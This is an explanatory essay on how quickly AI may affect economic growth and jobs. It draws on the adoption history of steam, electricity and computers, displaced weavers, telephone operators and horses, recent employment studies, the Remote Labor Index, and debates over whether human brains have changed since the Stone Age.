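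METR also analysed OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

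This looks like the start of an explosion, but a one-time recovery could produce the same bend. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that its president described as two years of research coming together. Loss is also only a partial measure of ability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

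### Economists' growth forecasts

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of American automation since 1950. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, incomes become infinite around 2060. In both cases automation produces more ideas, which lead to further automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

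| Economists | Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Effect of AI over the next decade | Less than 0.1 percentage points a year added to productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | The same, with different empirical choices | 0.7 percentage points a year |
| Median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues (2026) | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | Growth of 3.5% a year |
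| Jones and Tonetti | AI continues past patterns | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |

Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They seem to have changed already. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), written a few weeks before the paper's current version, cites a 4% gain in output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Those figures may come from a more cautious scenario, but forecasts this sensitive to their assumptions can't provide a date for the explosion.

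The fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor (2026), whose author considers this too slow. He expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. The record of recent forecasts gives him some support. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That is a good reason to expect automation earlier than most economists assume. But the growth forecasts depend at least as much on how much of the economy's work will still need people when automation arrives, which the test result doesn't show.

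## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to matter?

Models of explosive growth describe what happens once AI does the work, but mostly leave out how long firms will take to put it to use. Firms took decades to do this with earlier technologies. Economists measure the delay by estimating how much a technology added to productivity growth in each period. They count gains from the new equipment that firms bought and from the falling cost of making or running it. Where they can, they also count gains from using it in new ways, such as in a better factory layout.

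The economic historian Nicholas Crafts made such estimates for steam, electricity and computers. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) covers Britain, and *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) gives the American figures for electricity and for computers, which here include software and communication equipment.

| Technology | Starting date | Wide adoption | Largest measured effect | Percentage points added to yearly growth | Delay |
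|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | Level with water power by 1830 | 1850–70 | 0.38 | About 80 years |
| Electricity | Thomas Edison's first power station, 1882 | Half of factory power by 1919 | 1919–29 | 0.98 | About 40 years |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | From about 1980 | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | About 25 years |

The delays depend on the starting dates. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s. For electricity, *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* gives a delay of 90 years if we start from Michael Faraday's discovery of how to generate it. The delays from these earlier dates are roughly 140 years for steam, 90 for electricity and 50 for computers. They get shorter from one technology to the next with either set of dates, though three cases are weak evidence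 of a trend.

Steam, electricity and computers differed less in their total gains over their peak periods than in their yearly gains. Steam raised output per worker by about 8% over twenty years, electricity raised output by about 10% over ten years, and computers raised output by about 10% over five years.

### Why steam was slow

Steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. It therefore contributed almost nothing to growth during most of the Industrial Revolution. In 1830 steam engines had only just matched water wheels in total power, at 160,000 horsepower. When steam's contribution to growth peaked, about two thirds of it came from railways.

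Steam spread slowly mainly because the early engines were inefficient. For the same amount of work, a Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's engine 12.5 and the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century 5. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870. Until the cost fell, water remained the better choice for many mills. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of Britain's steam power, and farms used hardly any.

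Without steam, Britain would have lost less than these estimates of steam's contribution, because mill owners could have built more water wheels. Crafts cites an earlier calculation by the historian Nicholas von Tunzelmann that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had never invented his engine.

### How one factory went electric

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineering journals of the time to reconstruct what happened inside the factories.

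In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine turned a metal shaft that ran the length of each floor's ceiling. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. If the main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working, and turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

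Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so the change saved less than 1% of total costs.

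The large gain came when owners put a motor on every machine and took down the shafts. The machines could then stand in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and one department could expand without disturbing the rest. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so the average factory probably gained less. Still, the gain was many times larger than the saving on coal.

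Engineers knew about these benefits by 1901, yet most factories took another twenty years to get them, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962. Giving each machine its own motor often required buying five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving a group of machines with one motor. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and power companies did not overtake factories' own generators until about 1914. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to older factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable.

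New factories, often single-storey, gained the most, and the 1920s were a good time to build them. Labour had also become much more expensive after the First World War, and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, which gave owners a stronger reason to reorganise. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

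Electricity was only one cause of manufacturing's growth. Henry Ford's assembly line spread in the same years, and Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, also points to the rise of large companies run by salaried managers. Using David and Wright's comparison of industries, Crafts attributes 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's yearly growth, a little under half, to the new motors.

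Steam and electricity were slow for different reasons. A mill that moved from water to steam could keep its shafts, belts and layout, so the delay came mostly from the time needed to improve the engine. With electricity, good motors existed long before most factories could make full use of them. Rapid technical progress in AI would shorten a delay like steam's, but might shorten one like electricity's much less.

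### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David answered in *Computer and Dynamo* by comparing the computer to the electric generator, or dynamo, which had also seemed to promise more than the statistics showed.

Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon. Computers added 0.69 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, already more than steam did at its peak. Part of this lead arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for rising quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. Without the adjustment, the figure would be about 0.5, which is still higher than steam's peak and close to electricity's average of 0.56 between 1899 and 1929.

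Part of the early disappointment may also come from how statisticians count investment. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count the purchase as investment, which is part of the economy's output. When the firm's own staff spend months redesigning jobs and retraining colleagues, statisticians mostly record the wages and no matching output. Measured productivity is therefore too low during the reorganisation and rises too fast afterwards. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the *productivity J-curve* because a graph of it dips before it climbs.

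Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how it operates.

| Period | Workers making products | Workers redesigning the firm | Measured output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.2 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 33%. If statisticians valued the redesign at its cost, productivity would stay level for a year and then rise by 20%.

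The J-curve makes weak early results hard to interpret, because a redesign that will eventually raise productivity and one that never will produce the same early figures. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain disappointing results should say when they expect productivity to rise.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history to forecast AI's effects. They argue that methods, products and adoption each advance at their own speed, and that AI will take decades to spread through the areas where mistakes are most serious. They also describe electricity and the internet as normal, so they aren't calling AI unimportant.

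The examples in the table come from Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and abilities | Large language models | The pace of research |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable enough to use |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Finding good uses and learning new habits |
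| Adaptation | People and organisations change what they do | Extreme personalisation | Existing ways of working, institutions and regulation |

A high test score is evidence about the first stage only. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Organisations have good reason to start small and learn slowly where a failure can kill someone, even with better models.

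Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published the following month, Narayanan and Kapoor call this reaction strange and suggest that readers who reacted this way may have misunderstood the thesis. Their forecast of slow effects does not require AI research to stall, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute it. The forecast has to be tested against how people use AI.

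Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argued in 2024 that even a change of era is slow. He accepts that AI could begin an "intelligence age" with sustained growth above 10% a year, but guesses that the transition will take decades. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took centuries. Two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Steam engines were always too heavy for most farm work, which was mechanised only after the petrol tractor arrived.

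Crawford expects each transition to be faster than the last, so one that takes "decades" would still be the fastest in history. A child born when he wrote could grow up to find most of today's jobs transformed. Some of his evidence soon went out of date. He pointed out that the AI of 2024 had little memory and could barely plan, but the best models can now complete week-long tasks. His argument about redesigning whole systems has held up better because it does not depend on what AI could do that year.

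*AI is not normal technology* objects that a slow start does not make AI the same kind of thing as earlier inventions. Its effects could come gradually at first and then very quickly.

### Why AI could spread faster

Delays have been getting shorter, which is the simplest reason to expect a shorter one for AI. *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* cites research by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found that over two centuries countries adopted new technologies an average of about 45 years after their invention, but that the lag has shrunk. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, likewise finds a substantial lag for steam and electricity but not for computers. According to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he expects AI to take effect sooner than steam or electricity did, because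 countries now spend more on research and have better capital markets. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also expects AI to take effect faster than earlier technologies did, though not necessarily to produce the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts predict.

Each delay in the table is between a half and five eighths as long as the one before. If that trend continued, AI's delay would be 12 to 16 years, and its largest effect would begin between about 2035 and 2038, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If AI's delay were as long as electricity's, its largest effect would begin in the 2060s. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the gap between them shows how much the forecast depends on whether the trend continues.

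AI also reaches its users through phones and computers they already own. Factories had to wait for power lines, motors and new buildings, while an office worker can start using a chatbot within minutes. AI does need new data centres, but a single one can serve customers worldwide. This makes AI quick to try, but changing how a hospital or a bank operates takes much longer.

Unlike steam engines, capable AI may also help with its own adoption. A new computer system needs people to connect it to old records, test it and train the staff, and AI could do a growing share of that work. Several of Crawford's readers compared such AI to a skilled immigrant, who finds a job and learns it without waiting for anyone to redesign the economy. This is the best reason to think that AI could break the historical pattern. It would shorten the technical part of a reorganisation most. But electric factories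 were delayed by owners' reluctance to scrap working buildings as well as by a shortage of engineers. AI could overcome similar reluctance among the owners of hospitals and banks only by helping a competitor make their existing operations worthless.

AI could also differ from earlier technologies in how long its effects last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare it with three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity, but the gain stopped growing once everyone had one. The dynamo led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. They find that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. But they expect its contribution to growth to depend on how quickly firms adopt it, and adoption has historically been slow.

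### How far has AI spread?

Many more people have tried AI than have reorganised their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most of them used it only occasionally, so their use came to 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, the whole economy's productivity would rise by 0.1% to 0.9%.

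AI can bring large productivity gains on individual tasks. In studies that Baily and colleagues review, call-centre workers became 14% more productive with AI, and programmers finished a set task about 56% faster. But in a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, more than 80% of firms using generative AI had noticed no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, although many large firms reported lower costs in some departments.

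This looks a lot like the electric motor in the basement, with a new technology doing part of an old process, but there are other possible explanations. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving earnings unchanged. Bottlenecks elsewhere in the work may also keep the gains small.

National statistics can't yet show how long AI's delay will be. American productivity growth had risen noticeably by mid-2025, according to the June version of the paper by Baily and colleagues, but it was still far below its pace in the late 1990s. At the end of 2025, Kishtainy described AI's contribution so far as modest. Weak figures three years after ChatGPT are consistent with a delay of either 12 or 40 years. The J-curve would make the early figures weaker still.

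The surveys of 2024 and 2025 also mostly describe people using chatbots and coding assistants, before AI could do long tasks alone. AI companies have since gone furthest in using AI, but even at Anthropic, the pace of progress has risen much less than the amount of code written. Software is also an easy case, because programmers can test results quickly and need little permission from regulators.

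If AI follows electricity, its larger effects may appear first in new firms. Devine found that power companies found it harder to sell motors to manufacturers who already generated their own electricity than to those building new plants. A new insurer or law firm could organise its work around AI from the start, without replacing old systems or retraining a large staff. Customers moving from established firms to these new ones would probably be a better early sign of a fast transition than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

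## What happened to workers, and to horses?

When firms reorganise around a new machine, they need fewer people for some tasks and more for others. Over the last two centuries, most workers eventually found other work, although people whose trade disappeared often did badly. Working horses had no other work to move into when machines replaced them. Economists have argued for more than forty years about whether the history of workers or that of horses is the better guide to the future of human work.

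### Farmers, weavers and telephone operators

Farming provided more than 40% of American jobs in 1880 and provides less than 2% today, according to *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*. That is an average relative decline of about 2% a year, slow enough that much of it could happen through farmers retiring and their children choosing other work. Blue-collar jobs peaked at around 40% of the total between 1920 and 1960, then fell back to about 20%. Professional jobs, such as management, engineering and medicine, grew from under 15% a century ago to 45%. The essay's explanation is that people want more as they get richer. For example, American life expectancy rose from 49 to 79 between 1900 and 2019, but people still wanted better health, and health spending grew from 5% of national income in 1960 to more than 17%.

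Britain's handloom weavers fared much worse, although machines helped them greatly at first. The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheap, so there was more cloth to weave and weavers' earnings rose. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, calls the 1790s their "golden age" and argues that it helped to end itself, because weavers became so expensive that even a fairly inefficient power loom was worth developing. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Kishtainy recounts that Friedrich Engels later found weavers in Manchester working 18-hour days and barely surviving. Automating one task can raise demand for the people who do the next one, but only until that task is automated as well.

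Telephone operators are unusually well documented because machines replaced them suddenly and one city at a time. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years, dial equipment replaced most local operators in more than half of the network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched with similar cities that had not. It also follows women from one census to the next, using family trees to trace those who changed their names when they married.

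After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the switch were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. But women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, mostly in industries that had not employed such workers before, and some took lower-paid jobs such as serving food.

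Feigenbaum and Gross found that this recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Operators also made up only about 2% of employment for women of that age, and dial exchanges could not take over other jobs, such as typing.

### The dispute over British wages

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that British workers as a whole waited decades to gain much from the Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that the new technology made capital scarce and very profitable. The profit rate doubled, owners reinvested their profits, and wages began to keep up with output once there was enough capital for the new methods.

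In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) repeated the comparison with newer estimates of output. His wage figures use a cost-of-living index that Allen compiled.

| | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, 1780–1840 | +46% | +38% |
| Real wages, 1780–1840 | +12% | +18% |
| Workers' share of national income, 1800 | 56% | 56% |
| Workers' share of national income, 1860 | 44% | 60% |

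Pay still lagged well behind output in Crafts's figures. He emphasises the years from 1770 to 1820, when output per worker rose by 15.9% and real wages by 11.6%, but most of the gap opened after 1820. It had largely closed by 1850.

Allen and Crafts disagree more sharply about the workers' share of income, because they compare output with different measures of wages. Allen uses what wages could buy, while Crafts uses what they cost employers relative to the prices of British products. Suppose a mill pays a worker £30 a year and sells the cloth she makes for £60. New machines double her output and the price of cloth halves, so the cloth still sells for £60 and she still gets half. But if she spends her £30 on bread and rent, whose prices have not changed, she is no better off. The gain has gone to the people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

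Crafts's measure is the right one for calculating shares of income, and it suggests that profits gained share at the expense of landowners' rents. Crafts also points out that Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the older economy could have sustained without wages falling. He estimates that in the older economy the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a fairly good result.

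Other historians think wages rose much faster, by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840 according to Gregory Clark and by 35% according to Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Most wage series start from daily pay, and nobody knows how many days people worked. *Unreal wages?* instead uses payments to workers hired by the year, and finds that the older method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates.

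In a later paper, Crafts concludes that the period is not a template for how a new technology could do major harm to workers' living standards. He is probably right about the average worker, but the average obscures what happened to the weavers. Output per worker grew so slowly before 1830 that there was very little new income to share, so we can't learn much from the period about what would happen to pay if AI raised output many times faster.

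### Why horses ran out of work

Horses also worked alongside new machines for a long time before any machine replaced them. *Learning more from horse employment history* points out that in 1910, after decades of rapid invention, horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1915, according to the magazine Commonweal, and three million by 1960, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. Cars and tractors had taken over pulling and carrying, and horses could do hardly any other work.

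The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would become less important to production, just as horses had. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he had noticed that horses appeared to become more productive while tractors were replacing them. If a farm that used to need 100 horses now brings in the same harvest with 20, the harvest per horse has risen fivefold, but only because tractors are doing most of the work. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that an occupation is safe.

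American unemployment was above 10% in late 1982, and Leontief thought that each business cycle was leaving it higher than the last. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) counts several later periods when it was 5.5% or lower. Median real wages did not fall. In 2013 two Oxford researchers put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation within "a decade or two", and eleven years later the country had 22 million more jobs. Partly because of this record, most economists now dismiss the horse comparison, although the same warning about horses in 1880 would also have looked wrong for thirty years.

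Unlike horses, people can retrain, though this helps only while there is other work to retrain for. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people often want to deal with other people, so some jobs would survive even if a machine could do them. A decade ago, they also thought that machines were not on track to do everything better than people within the next few years, but that is much less reassuring now.

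People also own property, vote and buy things. Property and votes protect incomes more than jobs. Someone who owns shares in a highly automated company can live well without working, and voters can tax such companies to support people who own nothing. Horses had no claim on what tractors produced. Firms need customers, but that is a less convincing reason to think they will always need human workers, since people without an income can't buy much and a small number of rich owners can.

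Economists also appeal to comparative advantage. Even if machines were better at everything, there might not be enough of them to do everything, so it would make sense to use them where they were most valuable and leave the rest to people. People would then still have some work, but it might not pay a living wage. If a machine could do an hour of someone's work for $2, and there were plenty of machines, no employer would pay the person much more than $2 for that hour. A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but for most farmers the work was no longer worth the cost of the feed.

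### Do new tasks appear faster than machines learn them?

Whether machines replace people as they replaced horses depends largely on whether new tasks for people appear faster than machines take over existing ones. Kishtainy describes how the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish a "displacement effect", in which machines take over workers' tasks, from a "reinstatement effect", in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as those of engineers and software designers. On this account, displacement was stronger early in the Industrial Revolution and reinstatement was stronger in the 20th century.

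Suppose people start with 100 kinds of paid task. Each year some new ones appear, and machines learn a fixed percentage of those that people still do:

tasks next year = tasks this year × (1 − share learned) + new tasks

The rates in the table are invented.

| New tasks for people each year | Share machines learn each year | Tasks left after 10 years | After 30 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
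| 3 | 2% | 109 | 123 | 150 |
| 3 | 3% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 10% | 54 | 33 | 30 |
| 0 | 10% | 35 | 4 | 0 |

The number of jobs need not fall when people are left with fewer kinds of task, because spending on those tasks can grow, as it has in health care. In the third row, everyone might still find work in the 30 remaining tasks. In the last row, no tasks are left for people, either because no new ones appear or because machines can do the new ones from the start.

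In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI could leave displaced workers with no new jobs to move into. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people took next. An AI system with general mental skills might be able to do a new job as soon as it appeared.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues measured how much freelance computer work AI can do without help. Their index contains 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the original instructions, any files needed and the product a professional delivered. The median completion time for the professionals was 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200. Human judges compare the AI's product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as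 good.

In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many agents handed in corrupted or unfinished files, and some made videos lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The number of successful projects rose from about six to nearly a hundred. In the table's terms, AI learned about 40% of the remaining projects in thirteen months, far faster than any of the invented rates.

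The index covers only part of the economy, however. It leaves out physical work, anything that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's ranking in search engines. Every project also comes with clear, complete instructions, which real clients don't always provide. A cheap logo counts as much toward the score as an expensive set of building plans. In 2025 the projects the best agent completed made up only 1.2% of the total value, about half of what its score would suggest. A business that used an agent with a 41% success rate would still have to find out which projects were good enough.

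### Jobs since ChatGPT

Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do, or help with, many of its tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for several million American workers up to June 2026 and finds no sign of job losses across the economy. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown by about 4%, compared with 6% for all workers in the sample.

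Workers aged 22 to 25 have done much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

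Research in Germany and France has found something similar. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, reports that employment has fallen among people starting their careers in occupations exposed to AI, while overall employment has been stable. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that in France permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but that total staff numbers have changed no differently at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms.

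It is not clear how much of this AI has caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of it. The gap they found shrinks when they allow for differences in education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes research that found job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, when interest rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. High interest rates also would not obviously hurt young workers most in the occupations where AI replaces tasks, so AI is probably at least part of the cause.

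Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that recent American graduates were no more likely than usual to be unemployed in the summer of 2026. This is compatible with the payroll figures, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead is not unemployed. When dial exchanges replaced telephone operators, young women who would once have taken those jobs also found other work. The change did the most harm to women who were already operators, but experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI show no comparable loss so far.

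*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) examined how American occupations changed between 2019 and 2024. According to CFO Dive, it concluded that exposure better predicts which occupations will be restructured than which will shrink. Some exposed occupations are shrinking, though. The Daily Herald reports that the United States had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8%.

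Steady overall employment is only weak evidence about the next few decades, since horses were still indispensable in 1910 and factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Brookings notes that the studies focus on occupations that exist today, so they could miss new kinds of work that AI creates. The Remote Labor Index has the same limitation, because all its projects are work that people were already paid to do. Economists therefore have much better measures of how quickly machines learn existing tasks than of how quickly people gain new ones.

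## Have human minds stayed the same since the Stone Age?

People who lost one trade could often take up another, because humans can learn jobs that did not exist when they were born. Many writers believe this ability is very old. They argue that a baby born 50,000 years ago, if raised in a modern city, would learn to read, do algebra and use a phone about as well as its classmates. If they are right, people with much the same minds created farming, cities and industry.

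The claim that human minds have stayed the same since the Stone Age is about inherited capacity, meaning what a newborn could learn with a good upbringing. What adults can actually do has clearly changed, since few people could read in 1800 and most can now. The weak form of the claim is that a Stone Age baby raised today would fall somewhere within the present range of ability. The strong form is that a thousand such babies would do as well on average as a thousand born today. Nobody can run the experiment, but the evidence for the weak form is much better.

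### What writers on AI conclude from it

In *Better without AI*, Chapman argues that very powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. He thinks the Industrial Revolution almost certainly owed nothing to a rise in innate intelligence. He is responding to the common argument that humans are more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so an AI more intelligent than humans would be unimaginably more powerful than them. Chapman says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, but this is an exaggeration, since people used fire and hunted large animals long before they farmed.

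Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also divide "intelligence" into capability and power. They use the distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) sets out the case that humanity owes its success to general intelligence, including its growth from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion today. But if human minds stayed the same throughout, intelligence alone can't explain why nearly all of that growth came in the last few thousand years.

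If human minds have stayed the same, that can also be a reason to expect AI to bring changes unlike those of the past. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the human brain as limited in its number of cells, its energy supply and the speed of its signals. Artificial systems need not have the same limits. Every invention in the historical record came from brains with these limits, so on this view the record contains no example of what happens when the limits are removed.

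In *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an episode of Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asks the Harvard geneticist David Reich whether there is a lot of room for intelligence above the human level. Patel reasons that evolution also had to give people working immune systems and much else, while AI developers can concentrate on intelligence. Reich agrees that there is a lot of room, as there is for height and many other traits, but he expects that pushing any of them to an extreme would have serious drawbacks.

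### Fossil skulls

Human brains reached their present size long before 50,000 years ago. The oldest known skulls of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and held brains of around 1,400 millilitres, well within today's range.

Early human brains had a different shape from ours. For *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz scanned 20 fossil skulls and made digital casts of the space inside. The oldest casts are long and low. They become rounder over time and reach the modern form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) explains that the rounder shape comes from bulging over the parietal lobes, which help with planning and memory, and the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and has a role in language. In living people the round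 shape develops in the months around birth, when the brain is forming many of its connections, so the researchers suspect that thinking changed too. If they are right, a baby born 50,000 years ago might have had a slightly different brain from ours.

The brain itself may not have changed. *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens* (2022) compares 160,000-year-old fossils of children and adults from Herto, in Ethiopia, with living children and adults. It concludes that the odd shape of the early adult braincases probably came from diet and way of life rather than different brain anatomy. The anthropologist Christoph Zollikofer warns in Natural History's *Turning Brain Evolution on its Head* that changes in the braincase "do not directly inform changes in the brain". Even if the brain became rounder, nobody knows whether a rounder brain learns better.

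Researchers also dispute whether human brains have shrunk. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues argued that brains began shrinking about 3,000 years ago because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others. Their data came from 987 skulls, the oldest from an ape that lived nearly ten million years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022, *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*) point out that 578 of these skulls were assigned to the last hundred years, while only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they kept only *Homo sapiens* and replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century, the decline disappeared.

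DeSilva and his colleagues answered in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century can give one unusual skull as much weight as hundreds of others. In their corrected data, *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the Ice Age average 1,458 millilitres and recent ones about 1,304. They also cite 19 earlier studies that found decreases averaging 8.5%.

Villmoare and Grabowski's criticism of the 3,000-year date is strong, because there are so few skulls from around that time. But comparing Ice Age skulls with recent ones doesn't require knowing when the change happened, so some shrinkage is likely. The amount depends on which people are used to represent humans today. The fall is 8% rather than 11% if the modern average is 1,345 millilitres, the figure calculated in the reply from studies its critics had cited.

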